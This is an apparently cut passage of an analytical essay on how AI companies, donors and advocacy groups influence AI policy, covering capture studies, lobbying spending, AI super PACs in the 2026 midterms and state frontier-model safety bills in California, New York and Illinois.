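Meeting records don't reveal what people said, so some researchers ask insiders. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They approached nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed interviewees a list of ways in which industry might influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. The six most common answers were:

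| Channel | What it means | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Direct contact, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through funding and partnerships | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing them selectively | 9 |
| Status | Using officials' respect for technical experts and executives | 7 |
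| Media capture | Shaping news coverage | 7 |

These numbers measure reputation, so the fifteen mentions of agenda-setting show only that it came to mind more often than advocacy, not that it changed more laws. But interviewees also described how a channel might work. A former congressional staffer said companies like to fight in the "technical weeds", where they know more than anyone else and can produce the statistics. Others feared that companies' voluntary safety policies would become the template for regulation.

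In one case, a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, left to become a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. The aide's connections could explain this, but Microsoft was also OpenAI's main backer and might have had a strong presence anyway.

Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many were uneasy about its influence. They mainly feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, which David Sacks later accused Anthropic of doing. Interviewees also named 14 goals for regulation, from preventing harm to providing legal certainty, which makes it hard to agree on when a policy has gone against the public interest.

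Only four experts considered donations and gifts an important channel, but the interviews took place almost three years ago, before the industry's AI super PACs began spending on elections, so that number is a poor guide to 2026.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane (2026), of Trinity College Dublin, and six colleagues, including researchers from the University of Edinburgh, TU Delft and Carnegie Mellon University, looked for signs of corporate capture in news stories. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, they analysed 100 stories published around the AI Act negotiations and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France between 2023 and 2025. They found 249 cases that fitted one of 27 patterns of capture.

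One of the most common patterns was "narrative capture", such as the claim that regulation stifles innovation. Another was "elusion of law", which covers violations and contentious interpretations of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour laws. Breaking a copyright law isn't the same as changing it, so the 249 cases can't all be instances of influence over AI rules.

Journalists can uncover a good deal about lobbying. They report when a former minister joins an AI company, and they sometimes obtain documents a company never meant to publish. Wei and colleagues cite press reports to support their point that many companies back regulation in public but are much less supportive in private.

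Most private lobbying, however, never reaches a journalist. Reporters rarely write about a phone call in which an official rejects a company's request, or a routine meeting about a definition, but they can easily report an executive's speech at a summit. News coverage therefore makes public arguments seem more common, relative to private contacts, than they are. The reporters in this sample were also covering big events, where companies and governments had prepared messages for them. Several stories could describe the same episode, so the 249 cases in the news may represent fewer separate attempts at influence.

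Searching for patterns of capture also doesn't reveal how often attempts at capture fail. If a government hears that regulation stifles innovation and passes a strict law anyway, the claim still fits the pattern. The study is therefore more useful as a catalogue of tactics than as an estimate of how often they work. A member of the team, quoted by the University of Edinburgh, acknowledges that they can't draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of power, though they think the attempts hint at that loss.

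### Where the findings conflict

The sharpest disagreement is about whether companies have already captured AI policy. Corporate Europe Observatory says that Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the large technology companies "successfully captured the policy-making process" in the EU, while most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed rejected that description of the United States. Both could be right, since the EU had just negotiated a detailed law and the United States had no comparable one to capture. They also apply different standards. Wei and colleagues count a policy as captured only if it resulted from industry influence and harms the public interest. Corporate Europe Observatory assumes that weaker rules for general-purpose models are bad for the public, which Mistral's supporters dispute.

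The studies also seem to disagree about how companies use information. Nine of the interviews described companies using what they know to their advantage, yet Tran and colleagues found that businesses supplied less evidence than universities or civil society groups. Both findings can be true if companies gain their advantage by withholding information. For example, an agency can't examine training data that a developer won't disclose, and counting citations won't reveal the omission. Only one interviewee mentioned companies overwhelming officials with information, which is consistent with what Tran and colleagues found in the dockets.

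It is harder to tell what companies want. In the 2020 consultation, technology companies rated the importance of mandatory requirements at just over 4 out of 5. Three years later, Microsoft asked governments to remove independent experts from the rules for foundation models. The company may have changed its mind once the rules threatened its own products. It may also never have wanted outsiders to check them, as the questionnaire asked about human oversight in general, not about who should do the checking. The wording a company sends governments in private is better evidence of what it will accept than the scores it gives in a public survey.

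## Who spends money on AI politics, and what has it bought?

The companies that meet officials about AI also pay lobbyists to deal with Congress and federal agencies, and some of their executives, investors and staff fund super PACs. Super PACs focused on AI spent more than $70 million in the 2026 midterm elections. Much of it supported candidates who lost or who would almost certainly have won without it. The money could still have had an effect, because politicians may change what they do to attract or avoid it.

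### Federal lobbying

Meta spent $26.3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, more than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. It stayed well ahead in the first half of 2026:

| Company | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1m | $6.0m |
| Google | $2.9m | $3.6m |
| Microsoft | about $2.3m | $2.7m |
| Anthropic | $1.6m | $2.0m |
| OpenAI | $1.0m | $1.2m |

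Most of these figures come from two 2026 Axios articles, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*. Microsoft's first-quarter figure is the half-year total in Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* minus its second-quarter figure. Anthropic's second-quarter figure is derived from the $3.17 million combined total for Anthropic and OpenAI in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic alone spent more than Nvidia that quarter. Its first-quarter spending was more than four times what it had been a year earlier.

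Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, again the most of any big technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). In *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, calculated that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million that quarter, 61% more than in the same quarter of 2025 and 23% more than in the second quarter. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but Stan's figures put the total at no more than about $5.1 million, since Nvidia spent less than Anthropic. POGO may have counted some money twice, because companies report what they pay outside lobbying firms and the firms report the same fees as income. The trend POGO found may still be sound, but its totals aren't comparable with those in the table.

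Federal law requires companies that lobby to report each quarter roughly how much they spent, which subjects and bills they lobbied on, and which chambers or agencies they contacted. They don't have to name the officials they met, state what they asked for or divide the total between subjects. Meta's filings cover online child safety, privacy and energy as well as AI, so an unknown part of its $6 million had little to do with AI rules. The reports mostly exclude advertising and gifts to think tanks. A conversation between a chief executive and the White House, such as Sam Altman's in July, may add almost nothing to the reported total even if it matters more than a year of meetings with aides.

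Counts of AI lobbying have the same problem. Public Citizen, a group critical of corporate power, found that more than one in four federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025, as Moore (2026) reports in *AI Boom on K Street*. The filings list subjects but not hours, so they don't show how much time each lobbyist spent on AI. Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026) reports that lobbying firms earned a record $37.2 million from AI-related work in the last quarter of 2025. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) gives a figure of more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36% from a year earlier. The two articles must be counting different things, because a 36% rise to $53 million implies about $39 million in the first quarter of 2025, which is more than the "record" reported for the end of that year.

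The effects of lobbying are even harder to establish. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* says that big spenders "have been rewarded" with federal support for data centres and an end to the ban on selling advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia wanted to sell those chips and increased its lobbying sevenfold in 2025, to $4.9 million. But this is preference attainment, which doesn't prove influence, and the Trump administration had its own reasons for wanting American companies to sell and build more. Causation can also run the other way, because companies hire lobbyists when they are in trouble. Anthropic's spending rose while it was fighting the Pentagon over how the military could use its models, so comparing spending with results that quarter could wrongly suggest that lobbying makes officials hostile.

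### The election networks

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs launched in August 2025, supports candidates friendly to the AI industry. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Gage lists another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The network, which has one arm for Democrats (Think Big) and one for Republicans (American Mission), wants light regulation under a single national framework. Its co-leader Josh Vlasto denies that it opposes state laws as such, and the network supported the final version of New York's RAISE Act, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026).

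Public First, its main rival, wants stronger safeguards. The network's central organisation is Public First Action, a nonprofit with ties to three super PACs, one bipartisan and one for each party. The nonprofit doesn't disclose its donors, but Anthropic has disclosed its own gifts, which Gage puts at $40 million. Dario Amodei gave $1 million to the network, and other Anthropic staff have given to its super PACs. Public First has fought attempts to override state laws, though its head, Brad Carson, told CNBC that he would accept a federal override as part of a "comprehensive" national law. The two networks also agree on protecting children online.

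This is only roughly a fight between OpenAI and Anthropic, as journalists often describe it. CNBC's list of donors to Leading the Future doesn't include OpenAI. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave its money on condition that none of it went to elections. That condition has a limited effect, because a nonprofit can spend Anthropic's money on public education and save other donors' money for campaigns.

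The populist groups are newer and much smaller. *Guardrails Alliance* (Constantin, 2026) describes the group of that name as a $5 million super PAC of tech workers and unions. The group opposes candidates from either party who are backed by the AI industry, and says it wants to make AI money "politically toxic". Tomorrow Together, led partly by a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, also concentrates on defeating candidates. On the right, the Alliance for a Better Future supports Republicans.

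Reporters call Leading the Future the biggest AI network because it raised the most, but by 6 November its side, the Tech Right, had spent only $27.9 million through super PACs, compared with $44.4 million for the safety and populist groups together. Super PAC money was thus on both sides of the regulation debate, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The lobbying money was not all on that side either, since Anthropic, one of the three companies whose lobbying POGO had added up, calls for mandatory safety testing.

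### Why the published totals differ

Articles about AI money in politics give totals from about $70 million to more than $500 million. Many of the larger figures include cryptocurrency companies, which spent more than AI groups and used similar tactics. Molly White, a writer who tracks both industries, explains on her site *Tech Influence Watch* that donations, committee funds and election spending are the same money at three stages, so adding them together counts it more than once. The table compares her figures, including those in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026), with totals from The Nation (2026) and Gage.

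| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $526.6m | Donations by AI and crypto companies and people connected with them | White |
| Over $321m | Money that AI and crypto super PACs had collected by May | The Nation |
| $249.5m | Spending by AI and crypto super PACs on federal races to 3 November | White |
| $79m | The AI groups' part of that spending | White |
| $72.3m | Spending by AI super PACs to 6 November | Gage |

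Some descriptions mix the stages. White wrote in *I’m launching Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics* that the two industries had "spent" more than $400 million to buy Congress. Donors had given that much, but the super PACs had spent only about $250 million on races by election day. The last two rows measure the same stage, so they probably differ because the trackers include different committees.

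Leading the Future told CNBC that it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, but its main super PAC had reported only $75.1 million by the end of March 2026, according to Americans for Financial Reform's *Big Tech and crypto money is flooding the midterm elections*. The larger figure may include pledges, or money for the group's nonprofit, Build American AI. By the end of March, the main super PAC had also given $10 million to each of its two arms, so adding up all three committees' income would count that $20 million twice.

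Even complete filings don't always show where the money ended up. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to an Intercept investigation summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future didn't respond to the Intercept's questions.

### The Alex Bores primary

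The most expensive AI contest was the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, on 23 June 2026. Alex Bores, the state assembly member who had sponsored the RAISE Act, was one of the candidates. Think Big was spending against him by March. CNBC reports that Leading the Future opposed him largely because he had pushed for a stricter law than the one Governor Hochul signed.

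The two networks spent $21.3 million for or against Bores, according to Sledge. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives a higher total, $19 million for Bores and $8 million against him, because it includes other groups that want more regulation. Leading the Future opposed Bores without supporting another candidate.

He came second to Micah Lasher, another member of the state assembly, who won with 39% of the vote. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and pledged to pursue much the same AI rules. On election night he told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

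Bores lost even though his side spent $19 million, more than twice the $8 million that Leading the Future spent against him. Lasher also had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York, which brought the total spent against Bores or for Lasher to $18 million. Observers had expected Lasher to win, so it is unclear whether the attacks on Bores changed the result.

Leading the Future gained little in policy, because the seat was going to a Democrat who favoured AI regulation whichever of the two men won. Its spending may have served as a warning to others, and Public First lost the chance to say that it had elected a well-known champion of AI rules. Bores told the Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of ...".

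The primary also skews the national figures toward Democrats. According to White's election guide, AI super PACs spent $50.2 million to benefit Democrats and $28.8 million to benefit Republicans. Her other figures imply that about $27 million of the money went to this one primary, where an attack on one Democrat counts as help for another. Without it, the AI groups' spending was split fairly evenly between the parties.

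### The November results

After the primary, Leading the Future became more cautious. It spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, and had just over $20 million left at the end, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The table shows the results for the main candidates linked to each network in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (Gage and White, 2026), excluding Leading the Future's safe seats.

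| Network | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Jared Moskowitz (D) | Darline Graham, Aaron Flint, Laurie Buckhout (all R) |
| Public First | Manny Rutinel, Brian Poindexter, Bob Brooks, Scott Wiener (all D), Pete Ricketts (R) | Carlos De La Cruz, Rhett Marques, Scott Singer, Alex Mealer (all R) |
| Alliance for a Better Future | None | Susan Collins, Mike Rogers, Ashley Hinson, Roger Marshall (all R) |

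Leading the Future spent more on Graham, who ran for the Senate in South Carolina, than on any other candidate. Stan puts the total at $4.8 million and White at nearly $4.1 million, while Gage found $3.2 million in federal records. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". In other races the networks had spent only on the primary. Leading the Future put $509,000 into Buckhout's primary, for example, and she won the nomination before losing the general election. A loss in the table therefore doesn't always mean that a network's advertising failed.

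The candidates' party explains these results better than which group backed them. All five Democrats in the table won and 11 of the 12 Republicans lost, so someone who knew only the parties could have predicted 16 of the 17 races. Public First did better than the industry's groups mainly because it backed more Democrats. The Republicans it backed did almost as badly as those the industry's groups backed. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats and won control of Congress. Most of these candidates would probably have had the same result without any spending by AI groups.

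The populists' perfect record needs the same caution. All six of Tomorrow Together's targets lost, as did all five of the Guardrails Alliance's. Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, was on both lists, so the two groups targeted ten people in total. Nine were Republicans in a terrible year for Republicans. The tenth, Jimmy Gomez, was a California Democrat who lost to a progressive. The swing against Republicans can't explain his defeat, but it is only one race.

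AI may also have contributed to the Democrats' success. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that opposition to data centres helped shape some key races. If so, the wave and the argument about AI were partly connected, though voters' anger about data centres is still distinct from the effect of super PAC spending. To estimate the effect of that spending, researchers would have to compare candidates' vote shares with those of similar candidates in similar districts where no AI group had spent money.

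### What a win rate measures

Both big networks had excellent records before November. CNBC reported in July that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed had won their primaries, one had lost, and two had contests still to come. Bores was the only Public First candidate to have lost. Both networks could do so well because they rarely opposed each other and often backed candidates who were already likely to win.

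The cryptocurrency network Fairshake, whose methods Leading the Future copied, shows how this works. After the midterms, its spokesman said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White counted the races slightly differently in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) and separated the easy ones from the hard ones:

| Type of race | Won | Total | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
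| Fairshake's candidate was the favourite | 74 | 74 | 100% |
| Competitive | 10 | 18 | 56% |
| All | 84 | 92 | 91% |

Fairshake's headline win rate mostly reflects how many safe seats it included. If it had chosen sides in the 18 competitive races by tossing a coin, it could have expected to win nine of them, for an overall rate of 83 out of 92, or 90%. If it had lost all 18, the rate would still have been 80%.

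Fairshake's record looks much worse when measured by money instead of races. About half of the $154.5 million it spent backed candidates who lost. The largest loss was in Ohio, where the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, but he beat Husted.

Even the 56% doesn't measure influence, because it doesn't show what would have happened without the money. Suppose one network backs ten candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning, and its spending changes nothing. It can expect nine or ten victories. Another network backs ten underdogs and raises each one's chance from 20% to 40%. The second network can expect only four victories, but it has more influence because its spending can be expected to add two seats for its side.

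White argues that spending on safe seats buys or rewards loyalty, since a member of Congress who was always going to win may still be grateful for $150,000 in advertising. That loyalty could bring access, or encourage a friendly legislator to work harder on the industry's bills, but neither effect would be visible in election results.

### Can money work when candidates lose?

A super PAC can also influence politicians who never face its advertisements. For example, a state senator who wants to require safety tests for AI models might drop her bill after reading that an industry group spent $8 million against Bores. The group would then have no reason to spend against her, so its influence on her would not appear in spending records.

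Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. He said Leading the Future wants to warn them that it will target them if they push for AI rules without consulting the industry, while Public First wants to assure them that they can count on its support.

The case that political spending deters legislators rests mainly on crypto. Fairshake and its affiliates helped defeat Brown in 2024, or at least claimed the credit. Brian Armstrong, the head of the crypto company Coinbase, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". In 2025 Congress passed a law on stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency. White thinks much of Fairshake's power in Congress came from legislators' fear of it. But the president also wanted the law, and some legislators may have believed in it, so its passage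 doesn't show how many votes fear changed.

There is less sign that politicians have been deterred on AI. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that candidates who favoured AI safety rules were "far from silenced" after the June primaries. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress, about half of them meant to reduce harms. Both are weak tests of deterrence, because they cover politicians who spoke up or proposed bills and miss any who considered a bill but kept quiet.

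The Bores race may not have frightened legislators much. Writing an AI safety law brought Bores $8 million in attacks and $19 million in support. A legislator who saw those totals might have decided that the subject was good for her career, or that she would rather avoid a race with $27 million in outside spending. Brown's return has also weakened the example that the industry's threats relied on.

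Populist groups are now trying to deter politicians from siding with the industry. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reports that Guardrails Action warned candidates in October that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety rules. The industry's donors may also have become wary. *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an In These Times article by two organisers of the campaign group Make the Road Action, says that Leading the Future pulled back before the vote because it feared its support would hurt candidates. Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told him that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centres and AI that might take people's jobs.

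The organisers go further and argue that taking technology companies' money caused politicians to lose their seats. They note that six of the eight incumbents who received the most from executives of Palantir, a data-analysis company, lost. Testing that claim requires comparing these incumbents with others in similar seats. If the executives gave mostly to vulnerable Republicans, many of the recipients would have lost in 2026 regardless of who funded their campaigns.

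Leading the Future says it is committed to several election cycles and that "2028 will show who actually cares". Its unspent $20 million makes this somewhat credible, and a threat can work as long as politicians believe it. But Sam Altman said in October, before the results were in, that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Carson said "We showed our might" after his network had lost most of its Republicans.

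Researchers could test for deterrence by looking at legislators who had supported AI rules before Leading the Future announced its campaign against Bores. If the threat worked, those facing difficult primaries should have sponsored fewer or weaker AI bills afterwards than colleagues in safe seats. The comparison would have to account for legislators in difficult races having less time to write bills on any subject.

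## How much have advocacy groups shaped AI policy?

Donors can also influence policy between elections by paying for staff who advise legislators and for organisations that help write bills. Critics of the AI safety community say a few rich donors have bought it far more power than its numbers justify. Many people in the community think industry has outmatched them. Events in Washington give some support to both claims. A series of state bills on frontier models is a better test, because anyone can compare what safety groups asked for with what became law.

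### Funded fellows in Washington

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Chuck Schumer was then leading the Senate's work on AI, and his three main allies, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Senator Richard Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay people who work in government.

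The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy had helped to set up. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) reports that Horizon gave people with technical backgrounds about ten weeks of part-time training, then paid them for a year or two while they worked for a government office or think tank. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that Horizon took no positions on policy, let fellows and their hosts choose the work, and refused money from donors who wanted specific policy outcomes.

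Those rules would stop a donor from giving fellows orders. A donor worried about AI risk might not need to, if people who share that worry are more likely to apply. However, some fellows have published essays against the apocalyptic arguments and heavy regulation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

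Critics disagree about whose interests the fellowships serve. Lazzaro presented them as an example of Silicon Valley's influence, because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic and because focusing on distant dangers might spare companies from rules about present ones. Tim Stretton of the watchdog group POGO told the Examiner that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". David Sacks, by contrast, accuses the same donors of turning the country against AI.

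The Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. One worked for Senator Jim Banks, who in August 2025 introduced a bill to give American buyers of advanced chips priority over foreign ones. The bill could be a success for the network, since many effective altruists support export controls, but national security hawks support them too. A senator who already worries about China also has good reason to host someone who understands chips. Banks's office didn't respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill.

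Jason Matheny runs the RAND Corporation, a large research organisation, and once sat on Horizon's advisory board. In October 2023 he told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and an action the White House was about to take on AI. President Biden issued an executive order on AI that month. Matheny was well placed to know, but he also had reason to tell his staff that their work mattered.

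The record of the senators Politico named is a rough measure of how much the fellows achieved. In May 2024 Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young published a roadmap for AI policy that had a section on risks but, Frazier notes, made headlines for its focus on innovation. Young told Politico that year that the more people learned about AI models, the more comfortable they were with the steps the government had already taken. Young's fellow may have improved the roadmap in ways outsiders can't see, but placing a fellow with each of Schumer's allies did not produce a push for strict regulation.

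### Did donors manufacture distrust of AI?

In November 2025, Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for Americans' distrust of AI. Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk. She traces more than $1 billion to a small circle of donors, above all Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder behind Open Philanthropy, and concludes that the movement is "top down" rather than grassroots.

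Her map is good evidence that a few people pay for much of the field, but it does little to show that their money shaped public opinion. The billion dollars includes money for studying the risks, and Open Philanthropy has funded technical research at AI companies as well as policy work. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of people in China but only 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in so many ways that this gap is almost no evidence of philanthropy's effect on opinion.

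Open Philanthropy replied that AI has enormous potential and unprecedented risks, and that it supports nonpartisan work on both. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out that most people fear cheating, bias and job losses, not the dangers the billionaires talk about. The polls support him. If donors spent a billion dollars trying to make Americans fear extinction, they have not succeeded so far, and the public worries about electricity bills instead.

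Coefficient Giving's total budget is an even worse measure of its political power. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the funder directed over $1 billion in 2025, but much of its money goes to causes such as global health and animal welfare.

### Was the safety side outmatched?

The Center for AI Policy, a safety group that lobbied Congress, argues the opposite in *AI's Lobbying Surge and Public Safety*, saying that its side has far less money than technology companies spend. It reports that OpenAI's lobbying spending rose from $380,000 in 2023 to $1.13 million in 2024, and that Microsoft spent about $19.5 million over the two years, though on many subjects besides AI.

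Either side can appear to have more money, depending on which spending is counted. Moskovitz's foundation Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Examiner, about 31 times what OpenAI spent on lobbying that year. But Horizon isn't a lobbying group, and five big technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, according to Lazzaro.

Safety advocates have also disagreed about what the number of lobbyists shows. One contrasted 299 corporate lobbyists with the safety movement's small staff. Another replied that outside lobbyists have many clients and may care little about any one issue. The second advocate added that in 2024 several people at one firm had represented both OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The first conceded that the number didn't measure influence, but said that with 299 people watching, industry would never overlook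 a bill it disliked, which is a real advantage for anyone who mainly wants to stop bills.

In 2024, Politico described a loose industry counter-campaign led by IBM and Meta and joined by Nvidia, a16z and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. They sought to persuade Congress that AI was more a business opportunity than an existential danger, and that strict rules would help China. Representative Ted Lieu had called himself "freaked out" by advanced AI in 2023, but a year later he doubted that Congress needed to crack down on it. Jay Obernolte, who chaired the House task force on AI, called licensing "the wrong path" after months of talks with IBM and its allies.

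Politico credited the campaign with changing how key lawmakers talked. Lieu's own reason was that he would need to know exactly what harm a law was meant to stop. The campaign may have encouraged him to ask this, but the safety side had also had a year to answer.

### SB 1047, the bill that failed

In February 2024, state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) lists three sponsors, the organisations that promote a bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a safety group; Economic Security California Action; and Encode Justice, a youth-led group. The bill's opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress.

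The June 2024 version covered models that cost over $100 million in computing power to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and make sure it could shut the model down completely. It would have been barred from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. From 2028 it would have needed a certificate from an outside auditor accredited by a new state agency.

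Nathan Calvin of the Action Fund told the broadcaster KQED that people could support the bill without believing that an AI would wake up and kill everyone, because hackers could use AI to take down critical infrastructure. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio also backed the bill.

In August Wiener removed the new agency from the bill, along with the explicit mention of shutdown and deletion as remedies a court could order, according to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, a summary on the campaign's website. IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* reports that many opponents were unmoved by the concessions. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying that rules should rest on empirical evidence and be able to change with the technology. MultiState describes major lobbying campaigns by the technology industry against the bill,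 but nobody can say whether Newsom would have signed it without them.

### Three bills that became law

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a policy. Wiener used their report as the basis for SB 53 in 2025. Encode and Economic Security California Action were sponsors again, this time with the Secure AI Project, another safety group. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) lists 48 supporters, including safety groups, unions, the University of California and the children's media group Common Sense Media. All eight listed opponents were business associations.

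Secure AI and its allies defended the bill by matching its main provisions to the experts' recommendations one by one. This was shrewd, because Newsom could hardly complain about a lack of evidence without rejecting the report he had asked for. But SB 53 required much less of companies. Large developers had to publish safety plans and follow them, but the bill set no standard for the plans. A supporters' letter also describes a version that let the attorney general change which developers the law covered. Under the final text, the state's technology department can only recommend changes.

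In New York, Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores sponsored a version of the RAISE Act that was closer to SB 1047. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported it. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reports that companies and start-ups urged Governor Hochul to make it more like SB 53, and the ban on unsafe releases was dropped during the negotiations. eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* reports that Hochul's opening offer would also have replaced penalties of $10 million to $30 million with penalties of $1 million. The final law allows penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

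The bill also lost its requirement for independent audits, though accounts differ on when. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says that the legislature passed the requirement and that it disappeared during negotiations that industry heavily influenced. MultiState mentions the requirement only as part of the bill as introduced, and says that legislators had removed whistleblower protections in an earlier amendment. If legislators also removed the audit requirement before they voted on the bill, lobbying of the governor can't explain its loss.

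Illinois brought the audits back in SB 315, sponsored by State Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech. The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House unanimously, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. NetChoice, TechNet and other trade associations opposed it, mainly because accepted standards for AI audits didn't exist yet. A coalition of start-ups called the audits expensive and feared the law would eventually cover more companies.

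OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, and in April 2026 it was also backing another Illinois bill, which would have shielded developers from liability for catastrophes. Anthropic opposed the liability bill, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI wanted matching state laws to form a national standard, an approach it called "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. A company that expects to be regulated somewhere may well prefer that state laws be similar.

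Schweikert (2026), in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, attributes the Illinois amendments to the state's emergency management agency, Secure AI, Anthropic and Senate Republicans. The amendments clarified who could carry out an audit, expanded what safety plans must cover, delayed a deadline from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that the bill created no civil liability. Schweikert doesn't say which of them asked for each change. Secure AI, a safety group, clearly influenced the text, but so did Anthropic, a company the law would regulate.

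The table compares the June 2024 version of SB 1047 with the three laws. It draws partly on Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed | Law | Law | Law |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No | No | No |
| Independent audits | From 2028 | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
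| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine, first violation | 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

Safety groups won requirements for public safety plans, incident reports and, in Illinois, audits, but no state banned dangerous releases. The possible fines also shrank. For a model that cost $1 billion to develop, excluding labour, the June version of SB 1047 would have allowed a first fine of $100 million, a hundred times the maximum in any of the three laws.

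Even the audits do less than SB 1047's sponsors wanted. Auditors in Illinois will check whether a developer follows its own safety plan, not whether the plan is good enough, so a developer could keep to its plan and still release something dangerous. Scott Wisor, Secure AI's policy director, pointed out this limit on the audits himself in Dougherty (2026), *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*.

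Comparing what advocacy groups wanted with what they got measures only preference attainment, but in this case there is also some evidence that they influenced the outcome. Newsom convened his experts because he had vetoed SB 1047, SB 53 followed their report, and New York and Illinois then adopted much of SB 53. Without SB 1047, all three laws would probably have come later or looked different. They might still have passed, since ChatGPT had made many legislators want to do something about AI.

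### How small groups get their words into law

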